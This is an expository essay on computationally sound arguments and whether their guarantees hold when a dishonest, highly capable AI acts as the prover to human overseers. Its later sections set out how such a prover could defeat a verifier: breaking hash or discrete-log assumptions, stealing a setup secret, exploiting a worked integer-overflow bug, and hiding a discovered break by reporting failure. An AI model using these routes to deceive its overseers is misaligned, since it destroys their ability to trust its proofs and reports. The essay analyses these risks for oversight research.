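# Computational soundness against a capable AI prover

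## What a computationally sound argument guarantees

A computationally sound argument is a protocol in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has much less computing power than the prover and does not trust it. If the protocol works, the verifier accepts true statements and rejects false ones, using a small fraction of the computation it would need to find out the truth alone. The protection against false statements holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers have accepted this condition since the 1980s, but it should be re-examined when the prover is an advanced AI system that may be dishonest and the overseers (the people who run the verifier) care a great deal about the answer.

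In this setting, a statement is a claim precise enough that the verifier could check it by computation alone. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) uses a form general enough for almost everything that follows. A statement consists of a program M, an input x, an output y and a number t, and it is true if M, started on x, outputs y after exactly t steps. "This software passes its test suite" and "this number has no factor below a billion" both fit this form. The protocol exists so that the verifier doesn't have to run M itself.

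### Two definitions of soundness

Any such protocol must first be complete, meaning that a prover that follows the rules can get a true statement accepted. Soundness limits what a prover that breaks the rules can get accepted, and it comes in two strengths. V denotes the verifier, and P* denotes a prover that may deviate from the protocol in any way. The soundness error δ is the largest probability with which P* can get V to accept a single false statement in one attempt.

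*Statistical soundness:* for every false statement x and **every** prover P*, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ δ.

*Computational soundness:* for every false statement x and **every efficient** prover P*, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ δ.

The probability runs over V's own random choices, which P* cannot predict. The definitions differ only in which provers the guarantee covers. Cryptographers reserve the name "proof" for protocols with statistical soundness and call a protocol with only computational soundness an "argument". Micali's "computationally sound proofs" are therefore arguments in this vocabulary. An ordinary written proof is the extreme case of statistical soundness, with one message, no randomness and δ = 0.

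Efficiency is measured relative to the security parameter, usually written λ or k, which is a number the parties fix in advance, such as the length in bits of the hash values they will use. Raising it should make honest work slightly slower and cheating much harder. A prover is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, whether that power is 3 or 50. A probability is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/λ^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. If an efficient prover repeats an attack that has a negligible chance of success as many times as it can, its overall chance of success is still negligible. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2008) defines computational soundness in these terms, requiring that every cheating prover of polynomial size succeed with negligible probability.

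Under this definition, the bound on a cheating prover's chance of success can vary with the prover, whereas in a proof one bound δ covers every possible prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a paper on using such protocols to oversee AI, points out that this chance depends on the prover's running time. The definition also uses "efficient" to describe how work grows as λ grows, so taken literally it gives no guarantee about a particular machine attacking a protocol with λ = 256. Such a guarantee needs explicit numbers, as in Micali's own definition, where provers that take up to 2^(ak) steps succeed with probability at most 2^(−bk), for fixed constants a and b.

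### An argument built from a hash tree

The standard example goes back to Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*. It has to overcome two obstacles.

Suppose the prover records a long computation in a million lines, and the verifier checks only a hundred of them at random. If a single line is wrong, the verifier will miss it 99.99% of the time. Complexity theorists solved this with the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which rewrites the record as a somewhat longer string in which any error affects many positions. If the statement is false, a checker that reads a few random positions rejects with probability at least one half, whatever string the prover offers. Forty independent checks bring the chance of a wrong acceptance below one in a trillion.

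The other obstacle is that even receiving the whole string would take more computation than the verifier is meant to do. If the verifier instead requested only the positions it needed, a dishonest prover could make up answers to suit the requests, and Micali notes that it would succeed every time. The prover therefore has to commit to one string before it learns which positions the verifier will check.

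A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, does this job. A hash function H turns inputs of any length into short outputs of, say, 256 bits. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision, and a hash function is good if nobody can find one. The prover writes its string into the leaves of a binary tree, labels each node above them with the hash of its two children's labels, and sends the verifier only the root label. In a tree with eight leaves, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, the prover can later reveal leaf 011 by sending its value together with the labels of nodes 010, 00 and 1. The verifier hashes leaves 010 and 011 to get the label of node 01, hashes the labels of 00 and 01 to get that of node 0, hashes the labels of 0 and 1 to get that of the root, and compares the result with the root label it already holds. Revealing one leaf of a tree with a billion leaves takes only thirty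 extra labels, which is less than a kilobyte.

The whole protocol takes four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and tells the prover which one. (The fresh choice stops the prover from bringing along a collision that it found earlier.)
2. The prover runs the computation, rewrites the record as a PCP, builds the hash tree and sends the root label.
3. The verifier picks random positions and sends them.
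4. The prover reveals those leaves with their accompanying labels. The verifier recomputes the hashes and runs the PCP check on the revealed values.

A prover can try to convince the verifier of a false statement in two ways. It can commit to a string and rely on the random positions missing the string's errors, which works with probability at most 2^−k after k checks. Or it can wait until it sees the positions and then reveal whatever values would pass, which requires a hash collision.

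### From a cheating prover to a collision

That last claim needs justification, since a prover might have a trick nobody has thought of. The justification is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful cheating prover into an algorithm that breaks a hardness assumption. Here the assumption is that no efficient algorithm finds collisions in a hash function picked at random from the family.

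If a prover can get a false statement accepted one time in a thousand, far more often than luck allows, the collision finder can run it as a subroutine and play the part of the verifier. It sends the prover the hash function and receives a root label. Then it saves the prover's internal state, sends some random positions and records the answers. It restores the saved state and sends other random positions, repeating this many times with the same root label.

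If every leaf showed the same value each time it came up, the answers would form one fixed string that passes the PCP check about one time in a thousand. No string can do that for a false statement, so some leaf must have shown two different values, each with labels that lead correctly to the same root. The hash outputs for the two sets of labels agree at the root, but the inputs differ at the leaf, so at some level H gave the same output for two different inputs, which is a collision.

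This reduction implies the soundness guarantee that if finding collisions is infeasible, so is cheating. The guarantee covers every efficient prover, whatever its strategy, and requires no insight into the prover's reasoning or goals, which is much of its appeal for anyone worried about a dishonest AI system. However, it depends on collisions being hard to find, which nobody has proved for any real hash function.

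The reduction's running time also matters, because it determines how strong the assumption about the hash function has to be. Barak and Goldreich observe that the obvious version of the analysis finds a collision only after work proportional to the size of the tree, which the prover chooses. If the tree is enormous, the collision finder is so slow that its success contradicts the assumption only if the hash function was supposed to withstand attacks on that scale. Their remedy is to pick one random leaf and generate only challenges that query it, so that the search for two conflicting values stays fast however big the tree is. With this change, ordinary collision resistance is enough, whereas earlier analyses had to assume hash functions that resist far larger attackers.

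False proofs still exist. A function that maps 512-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs has, on average, 2^256 inputs for every output, so collisions are abundant, and so are convincing arguments for false statements. A prover with unlimited time would find one. Micali called this "controlled inconsistency", meaning that the system contains proofs of false statements but the security parameter sets how much work it takes to find one.

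A mathematical proof is convincing no matter who wrote it. Micali concluded that a string that passes an argument's verifier is convincing only if we believe that the process that produced it had limited resources. He imagines a walker on a beach who finds such a string traced in the sand by wind and waves. Even there, he says, the walker can treat the universe as a computer that has been running for some billions of years, and ask whether that would have been long enough to find a false proof.

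### The random oracle

Reductions like the one above bound cheating in terms of an assumption. To get numbers, cryptographers often analyse a protocol in an idealised world where the hash function is a random oracle, a function that returns an independent random answer to each new input and the same answer when an input is repeated. Micali shows that an algorithm that makes N queries to a random oracle with k-bit answers finds a collision with probability below N²/2^k. With k = 256, even 2^64 queries give a probability below 2^−128.

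After using the oracle to build the tree, Micali used it again to remove the interaction. The prover feeds the statement and its root label into the oracle and treats the answer as the verifier's random choice of positions, a step known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. This reduces the four messages to one, which anybody can check later. Micali proved that a cheating prover who asks the oracle up to 2^(k/8) questions in this version succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/16), so long as k is large enough for the length of the statement. Setting k = 2,048, for example, limits a prover who asks 2^256 questions to a 2^−128 chance of success. The constants are very loose, since hash values in common use are an eighth of that length, but they do give a bound for a particular k.

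The theorem limits only the number of questions the prover puts to the oracle. Between questions, the prover may compute for any length of time. The result would therefore hold even if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), which would break most of cryptography.

No real program is a random oracle, so an engineer who wants to use Micali's construction has to replace the oracle with a real hash function. Soundness then rests on the conjecture that this substitution preserves it. Micali warned that Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi had shown that one can design special algorithms for which every substitution fails. Their examples are artificial, and Micali noted that they leave the question open for his own construction.

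### Shorter proofs and fewer rounds

People use arguments instead of proofs, despite their weaker guarantee, mostly because arguments can take much less work to verify. In Micali's system, the verifier's work grows with a power of the logarithm of t, the number of steps in the computation. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one to that logarithm, so the verifier's work barely increases. The prover's work is at most polynomial in t.

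Protocols with statistical soundness can be fairly efficient for some computations. The best-known, which Chen and colleagues use as a building block, is due to Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Its number of rounds grows in proportion to the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. For a chain of a million steps, the prover and verifier must exchange at least on the order of a million messages, while the hash-tree argument needs four, whatever the depth.

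The obstacle looks more fundamental for NP, the broader class of statements claiming that some solution exists that a quick program could check. Barak and Goldreich consider a single proof system that handles all such statements with statistical soundness and keeps the whole conversation within some fixed polynomial number of bits. If such a system existed, a machine with only about that much memory could work out the best possible prover's moves by going through all possible conversations, and so decide whether the statement is true. Every problem in NP could then be decided within the same fixed memory bound, however large the polynomial that bounds its checking time. Complexity theorists regard such a consequence as unlikely. Short verification for everything in NP therefore seems to require giving up soundness against an unbounded prover.

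### Why the question arises for AI

People who oversee AI systems increasingly want to check work that they could not do themselves, or could do only with impractical effort. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model being trained to draft long legal contracts. A person would have to read every passage of a draft to grade it properly, and would get only one training label from it. In principle, an argument lets the AI system do the work and produce evidence that the overseer can check quickly and mechanically. The classical protocols require a computation with an exact mathematical description, although Chen and colleagues have built single-prover versions for some computations that consult human judgement.

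An AI prover is useful because it can do things the overseer cannot, but computational soundness works only if there is also something the prover cannot do, such as find a collision. Micali wanted a prover that is "powerful but not-too-powerful", and he thought the restriction "hardly a limitation" in practice because no prover in our universe could ever carry out 2^1,000 steps of computation. He was surely right about the number of steps, but a sufficiently clever prover might not need that many.

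## Whether the standard adversary already includes an AI

The definition of computational soundness covers every efficient prover, and an AI system seems to be just another one. If so, the guarantee needs no amendment for AI, however capable the system. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system is a physical computation, so it carries out a limited number of steps.
2. Computational soundness covers every prover that stays within the limit, whatever its strategy.
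3. Intelligence is a matter of strategy. A cleverer prover makes better use of its steps, but it doesn't get more of them.
4. Therefore, intelligence gives an AI prover no advantage that the definition did not already allow for.

Some writers on AI reason roughly this way. Chen and colleagues say that some oversight protocols assume polynomial-time provers because AI models, though powerful, "are still computationally bounded". In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an opinion piece on an investor's blog, Keith Adams (2026) argues that computational hardness is a sturdier basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can and cannot do.

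The argument is mostly right about the definition, but it leaves out why anyone believes the hardness assumption, and a clever prover matters a good deal to those reasons.

### Is an AI system a bounded computation?

A language model produces each word with a limited number of arithmetic operations. It also makes random choices, which the definition allows. The model alone clearly satisfies the first premise, but an AI prover may include more than the model.

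An AI prover might run other programs, rent more computers or ask a mathematician for help. The definition covers all of this, because P* stands for whatever produces the messages that reach the verifier. The limit on steps then has to apply to the model, its tools and its helpers together. If the helpers include people, we also have to assume that their contribution is a computation that could in principle be copied and rerun, because the reduction saves and restores the prover's state many times, and nobody can do that to a person.

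The definition assumes that the prover can influence the verifier only by sending messages and cannot predict the verifier's random choices, so it does not cover a prover with a helper on the verifier's side. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that a proof system is sound only if the prover does not know the verifier's queries in advance. An AI system that can read the memory of the machine running the verifier is outside the definition, even if it does very little computing.

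A quantum computer performs different kinds of steps from an ordinary computer, and it could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do. A protocol that relies on factoring being hard might therefore be sound against efficient ordinary provers but not against efficient quantum ones. The definition of soundness has to specify whether it covers quantum provers, and the protocol has to rely on a problem assumed to be hard for the provers it covers.

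The proof of soundness also needs repair for quantum provers. The collision finder can't simply save the prover's state and try other challenges, because an unknown quantum state generally can't be copied, and reading an answer from it disturbs it. Cryptographers have since proved the hash-tree argument sound against quantum provers, using a more delicate rewinding technique and a stronger assumption about the hash function. Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so the original proof covers them unless they get access to a large quantum computer.

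The last difficulty is applying "polynomial time" to one fixed machine, which has a size and a speed but no growth rate. The reduction avoids this difficulty because it also works with explicit numbers. Suppose a prover takes T steps and cheats successfully with probability ε, and the reduction has to run it R times to find a collision, where R grows as ε shrinks. Anyone who had this prover could then find a collision in about R × T steps. So if nobody can find a collision in that many steps, no prover limited to T steps can cheat with probability ε.

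For illustration, if T is 2^80 and R is 2^30, the total is 2^110 steps. The best attack that works on any 256-bit hash function tries inputs until two have the same hash, which takes about 2^128 steps. The cheating prover would therefore give us a collision attack about 260,000 times faster. So the first premise still holds, provided we replace "efficient" with a number of steps that covers everything on the prover's side.

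### The hardness assumption

The word "every" in the second premise is correct, since the reduction works equally well on a simple script and on a superintelligence. But the theorem assumes that collisions are hard to find for every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. If that assumption is true, even a brilliant prover has no efficient attack to find, but if it is false, an efficient attack already exists and a brilliant prover may be the first to find it.

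No one has proved that collisions are hard to find in the hash functions now in use. Cryptographers believe they are because capable people have searched for years and failed. That record is some evidence that the problem is hard, and stronger evidence that the next team of human researchers will also fail. It is weaker evidence that an AI system much better at mathematics than any of them would fail.

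The third premise is therefore misleading. A more capable prover doesn't get more steps, but it may find a way to do the task in far fewer steps than anyone thought possible. The theorem would still hold, but its assumption that the task is hard might be false.

Such a discovery could come without warning. *Having Faith in Complexity* (2017), a complexity theory blog post, points out that an attacker can break cryptography without a proof that P = NP. Its author was not very worried about quantum computers, because people would see them coming and could change their protocols in time. But an algorithm that broke AES, a standard cipher built into computer chips, would cause an immediate crisis. That scenario assumes the algorithm becomes public. A dishonest AI prover would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the overseers would see only a series of accepted proofs.

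The worry has become less hypothetical since then. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, which it describes as resting on "shaky math assumptions". It cites several open problems that AI systems have recently resolved, including the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, which it credits the model Claude Fable with disproving in three dimensions. These results are only indirect evidence about arguments, because a counterexample in algebra is far from a fast algorithm for finding collisions, and the hash-tree argument doesn't use public-key encryption. AI attacks on actual ciphers would be more direct evidence.

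### An old dispute about superintelligence and encryption

People on AI risk forums have argued about this before, in response to a proposal to contain an unfriendly superintelligence with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Critics replied that people had broken every cipher so far or expected to eventually, and that an AI system might crack the scheme even if it couldn't factor large numbers quickly. One critic cited Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, who estimated in 1977 that breaking a 129-digit RSA key would take quadrillions of years. A team broke it less than twenty years later, using a factoring method that nobody knew in 1977.

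The other side thought that some problems are hard for any intelligence. Even a superintelligence can't complete a search that would outlast the universe with every atom working on it. They also said that ciphers in practice mostly fail because of the software and people around them. One participant called unbreakable encryption the easy part, since a real computer system has millions of places for errors and depends on staff who make mistakes.

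A third group accepted most of this but added that nearly all such claims depend on unproven conjectures. The standard exception is the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, which is secure against unlimited computing power. Others noted that people have a history of reusing the pads, which makes them insecure. Secure homomorphic encryption would imply that P ≠ NP, so nobody should be more confident that it is possible than that P ≠ NP. One participant put the probability that it is possible at about 75%, assuming P ≠ NP.

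Each side was right about part of the problem. Exhaustive search is hopeless for any prover, and the surrounding software is probably the weaker point. But any estimate of how long an attack would take assumes a particular algorithm, and Rivest's shows how wrong such estimates can be. In one exchange, two participants concluded that they disagreed only about how likely each kind of failure was. The argument about provers comes down to much the same disagreement, with statistical soundness in place of the one-time pad.

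### Verifiers trained against particular provers

Soundness against every prover is valuable even with its condition, as we can see from systems that lack it. Machine-learning researchers have applied the idea of provers and verifiers to neural networks, and they often train the verifier too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) rightly asks whether the guarantees in such work limit false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over some distribution of tasks.

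In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study verifiers that learn to question a more powerful prover. Their definition of a valid proof system requires soundness against every prover. They design a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover picks its best reply, and the verifier's score depends on the inputs where it does worst. They prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game. At such an equilibrium, the verifier could not do appreciably better by committing to a different strategy.

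The theorem leaves open how to find the equilibrium. Ordinary training isn't designed to find it, and usually lowers the average error on a sample of inputs instead. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this is also enough for the worst case under certain regularity conditions, which do not always hold. The choice of game also matters. They show that in an earlier game by Cem Anil and colleagues, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

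The first of two experiments used 10,000 small graphs, each with about ten points. The task was to decide whether two graphs were the same up to relabelling. With the basic one-prover protocol, the verifier learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly. Talking to the prover most helped verifiers that were too small to solve the task alone.

In the second experiment, which was closer to real oversight, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program met a description in ordinary English. Hammond and Adam-Day took human solutions to coding problems and had a language model insert subtle bugs into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifiers, and both were fine-tuned for eight rounds. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The best two, the basic protocol and a version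 with two provers that cannot communicate, improved accuracy by around 11%.

To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did significantly better than the lone verifier on this measure too, and the two-prover version did best. This usefully tests whether some programs reliably defeat the verifier, but it uses the same trained provers throughout. A stronger model, or one trained afterwards to beat the finished verifier, could find weaknesses that ten repetitions with GPT-4o would not reveal. Intelligence directly helps a cheating prover against a verifier like this, because the second premise of the argument doesn't hold.

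In their ethics statement, Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods lack the strength that the same theory has in cryptography, and that nobody should treat them as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that this sort of training teaches a powerful prover, at least in part, to mislead a weaker verifier.

Later work has the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as verifiers without training them further. Such a model may miss the flaw in an argument on subjects near the limit of its competence, so the paper claims only that the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness to mean that no possible proof gets a wrong answer past the verifier, but somebody would still have to prove that a particular trained network meets that standard.

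### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Amit and colleagues avoid this problem by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary program for one kind of question and proves that its soundness error is at most some small number s. The model then learns to give answers together with proofs that the program accepts. They call the result a self-proving model. The verifier has statistical soundness, even against a prover that knows exactly how it works, and this covers the worst case: every input and every wrong answer. The model's own guarantee, which they call verifiability, is an average over inputs drawn at random from a given distribution:

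Pr[V accepts the model's own answer] ≥ β.

Verifiability replaces completeness because a trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, and the overseer then has to ask again or do without. Verifiability and soundness together imply that the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. The published version of the paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), takes its title from the contrast between these two guarantees.

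The experiment used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 9 and 15 is 3, and a proof consists of two integers a and b with 9a + 15b = 3, such as 2 and −1. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 3 divides both 9 and 15. A prover that claims the answer is 1 would need 9a + 15b = 1, which is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 3. A claim of 9 fails because 9 does not divide 15. The same reasoning works for any pair of numbers, so s = 0 and no prover, however capable, can get a wrong answer accepted.

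Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

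For about 38% of pairs, the model in the second row answers correctly but fails to prove its answer. An overseer who uses only proved answers discards these correct answers, but also discards every wrong one.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model gets a reward whenever the verifier accepts. This would be dangerous if the verifier had a loophole, since exploiting it would earn the same reward as an honest proof. With a sound verifier, the model can earn the reward only by proving correct answers, apart from a chance s that the verifier accepts an incorrect one.

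Fixed verifiers can be more complex than this one. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language-model agents as provers. For six families of tasks, it proves a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million, even if the prover chooses its strategy adversarially. But someone has to design a verifier for each kind of question, and Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each. For long computations, the only practical verifier may be one from an argument system, which again requires the hardness assumption.

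### Four ways to accept a bad claim

Suppose that an overseer uses a fixed verifier of this kind, and that it accepts a claim that is false, or true but useless. There are four ways this can happen:

1. **The assumption fails.** The prover has an efficient way to do what the hardness assumption rules out, such as finding collisions.
2. **The attempt is lucky.** The assumption holds, but the verifier's random checks happen to miss the errors.
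3. **The verifier program is flawed.** The program that runs differs from the verifier in the theorem, or the prover can interfere with it.
4. **The statement is the wrong one.** It is true, but it doesn't imply what the overseer cares about.

The theorem bounds only the probability that a cheating prover succeeds by luck. It assumes that the hardness assumption holds, without bounding the chance that it fails. It also covers only the verifier as specified, not the program that implements it, and only the statement the overseer chose. If there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw the prover can exploit, reducing the soundness error from 2^−40 to 2^−80 makes practically no difference to the total risk. Unfortunately, a cleverer prover has the advantage in the areas the theorem leaves out, since it may find a better algorithm for the problem assumed to be hard, a bug in the program or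 a loophole in the statement.

The verifier for greatest common divisors rules out the first two, because it relies on no assumption and a false claim can't pass by luck. It could still have a bug. Suppose a programmer stores the numbers in 32 bits, so that any result wraps around at 2^32. A prover can then claim that the greatest common divisor of 9 and 15 is 1, and offer a = 954,437,177 and b = 0. 9a is really 8,589,934,593, which is one more than twice 2^32, so the program computes 9a + 15b as 1 and accepts.

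A perfect program still checks only the statement it receives. For example, a prover can give a valid proof that software passes its test suite even if the tests don't cover the behaviour that worries the overseer.

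## Which hardness assumptions soundness rests on, and what happens if one fails

Every argument system assumes that some problem is hard, but the problem varies between systems, and so does the damage if the assumption fails. In some systems, a prover could then prove any false statement with no more computation than a true one requires. In others, cheating would take less computation than before but still a lot, and the designers could restore the security margin with larger parameters.

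*SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) summarises which arguments need which assumptions. If the prover and verifier can exchange several messages, short arguments for every statement in NP need only collision-resistant hashing. One-message arguments for all of NP have needed something more contentious, such as a random oracle, program obfuscation (which hides how a program works but leaves it usable) or a knowledge assumption (that anyone who can produce an object of a certain form must know a particular recipe for it). Cryptographers have built one-message arguments for narrower classes of statements from more standard assumptions, such as the hardness of a lattice problem called learning with errors. These classes include claims about the output of any deterministic computation, such as Micali's "M outputs y after t steps".

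### What a break would give the prover

In the hash-tree argument, the root label is supposed to fix every leaf. A single collision lets the prover show either of two values in one place, but the rest of its string is as faulty as before, so the prover's chance of passing hardly changes. Above the lowest level, a collision is also usable only if each half of both colliding inputs is itself the hash of something the prover can reveal.

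The most dangerous break would be a fast method for finding collisions between inputs that have the form the hash tree requires. The prover could then build a tree in which it can change almost any leaf, wait until the random positions are chosen, and make up answers that pass the checks, even when the statement is false. Attacks on a hash function can progress toward this kind of break. The first published collisions in MD5, an older hash function, were between meaningless blocks of data in 2004, but within a few years researchers could choose how each of two files began and still make them collide.

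One-message versions can fail without any collision. In these versions, the hash of the root label determines which positions are checked, so the prover only needs a root label whose hash gives positions where its faulty string passes the verifier's checks. If the hash function behaves randomly, the prover can do no better than keep trying root labels. But if some pattern lets it work backwards from convenient positions to a root label, it can forge a proof, either of any statement or only of those that suit the pattern. Collision resistance doesn't rule out such patterns.

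Many of the shortest arguments use discrete logarithms instead. In a suitable group, raising a fixed element g to the power x is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover x, the discrete logarithm, from the result. Some elliptic curves also have a pairing, an operation that lets anyone check a multiplication between hidden exponents.

In a common design, somebody picks a secret number τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, and destroys τ. The prover encodes its record as a polynomial f and combines the published values into the commitment g^(f(τ)), which it can do without knowing τ. To show that f(z) = y, it sends g^w, and the verifier uses the pairing to check that

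w × (τ − z) = f(τ) − y.

If the claim is true, X − z divides f(X) − y exactly, and the prover can build g^w from the published values. If the claim is false, the division leaves a remainder, and nobody knows how to build g^w without τ.

A prover that can compute discrete logarithms can recover τ from g^τ, then use division to find a w that passes the check for a false value. Suppose f(X) = 3X − 1, τ = 7 and z = 3. Then f(τ) = 20 and f(3) = 8, so the honest w is (20 − 8)/4 = 3. To claim that f(3) = 12, the prover uses w = (20 − 12)/4 = 2, and the check passes. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the division always works.) Computing τ once lets the prover forge every proof that relies on this setup. A stolen copy of τ would do the same, so an AI system with access to the machine that ran the setup wouldn't need to compute a discrete logarithm.

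Learning with errors is the problem of solving many linear equations modulo a number q when each result includes a small random error. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations without the errors, but with them it combines the errors until they obscure the solution. Cryptographers use this problem to build homomorphic encryption. In some arguments, the verifier encrypts its questions this way, and the prover computes the answers without being able to read the questions. A prover that could solve learning with errors could read the questions and tailor its answers to make the verifier accept any statement, true or false. In other designs, the encryption hides part of the public setup. Breaking the encryption would invalidate the soundness proof, but the prover might still have to find a way to forge a proof of a false statement.

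| Assumption | Full break | Partial break | Large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-resistant hashing | Any false statement, with new work for each tree | Smaller margin; longer hashes restore it | Modest speed-up |
| Hash function in place of a random oracle | Any false statement, or only some | Fewer tries per forgery | Modest speed-up |
| Discrete logarithms and pairings | Any false statement, after one calculation per setup | Smaller margin; larger groups restore it | Full break |
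| Learning with errors | Any false statement if it hides the questions; otherwise unclear | Smaller margin; larger parameters restore it | No efficient attack known |

### What a record of failed attacks is worth

Like collision resistance, the other assumptions are supported mainly by a record of failed attacks. That record is weaker evidence about what a much stronger mathematician could break than about what people could break.

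When human researchers fail for decades to break a hash function, the risk of an attack by a much stronger mathematician falls less than the risk of an attack by humans. Suppose that, before anyone had studied the function, we gave a 10% chance to a practical attack that human researchers would have found by now, a 10% chance to one that only a much stronger mathematician would find, and an 80% chance to no practical attack. Decades of failure rule out the first possibility, so the risk from human attackers drops from 10% to zero. The stronger mathematician could have found either attack, so that risk drops only from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. This last figure is probably too high, since people who fail to break something often learn why it is hard.

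The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a typical case for trusting ML-KEM, a lattice-based encryption standard. The case is that no known attack exploits the scheme's extra algebraic structure, and that an asymptotic theorem links random instances of the underlying problem to the hardest ones. The first point reflects only the attacks found so far. The theorem describes behavior as the parameters grow, and relying on it still requires assuming that the hardest instances are hard.

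A claimed result in complexity theory suggests how a stronger mathematician might weaken confidence in a hardness assumption. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reports that OpenAI claims to have refuted the hypothesis, but that the claim is unconfirmed. According to the article, hundreds of papers have relied on the hypothesis since the 1990s. Ryan Williams, the MIT complexity theorist OpenAI chose to check the result, had spent years trying to refute a stronger version of the hypothesis, and still didn't believe it after his attempts failed.

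The obvious remedy is to have strong AI systems attack the assumptions first. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer, told NPR that only attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography would make us trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). This works only if we also hear about the attacks that fail. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, has asked AI companies to publish these along with the successes, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

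The AI system that attacks the assumption may also be the prover. If it is dishonest and finds a way to break the hash function, it could report that it failed and use the break to cheat. A failed attack by a different system, or by one with a strong incentive to succeed, would be better evidence that the assumption holds.

### Muddle and mathematics

Some of these assumptions deserve more doubt than others. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes mathematics with "muddle". Hash functions and symmetric ciphers (in which both parties share one key) are mostly muddle. Their designers chop up the data and mix it through many rounds, and can choose steps that leave as little pattern as possible.

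Designers of public-key cryptography have much less freedom. They need an operation that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Such operations need a lot of mathematical structure, and people have found only a few sources of it: factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and error-correcting codes. An attacker may be able to exploit the same structure. A mathematical discovery is therefore a more plausible threat to pairing-based and lattice-based arguments than to hash trees, and Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematics.

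The AI results of 2026 fit this pattern so far, with larger advances against lattice schemes and only a small one against a weakened version of the cipher AES. But this record is short, and a design that looks unstructured might have structure that people are bad at seeing.

In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, as far as anyone can prove:

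- *Algorithmica:* P = NP, or something close to it.
- *Heuristica:* some instances of NP problems are hard, but they are so rare that nobody can readily produce them.
- *Pessiland:* anyone can produce hard instances, but not together with their solutions.
- *Minicrypt:* there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but there is no public-key encryption.
- *Cryptomania:* public-key encryption is possible.

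In the first three worlds, every hash function has an efficient collision finder, and none of the arguments in the table is sound. In Minicrypt, learning with errors would be easy, and so would any pairing problem whose hardness would give public-key encryption. The hash-tree argument could still be sound there, although cryptographers don't know how to build collision-resistant hash functions from one-way functions alone.

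The possibility that we live in Minicrypt is the best theoretical reason to prefer hash-based arguments. But Minicrypt and Cryptomania describe which cryptography is possible as problem sizes grow, while a cheating prover only needs to break one function at one size. Even in Cryptomania, it could break SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs.

### What a proof about P and NP would change

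If somebody proved that P = NP by giving a practical algorithm, a prover could use it to build a hash collision one bit at a time. Whether two inputs with given opening bits can be extended to a collision is a question in NP, because anyone can check a collision quickly. Micali's theorem about random oracles would still hold, but it wouldn't help, because a real hash function is a public program that the prover could analyse with the algorithm. The worst case is that only the prover has the algorithm, since overseers who also had it could at least find solutions to NP problems themselves and would need the prover less.

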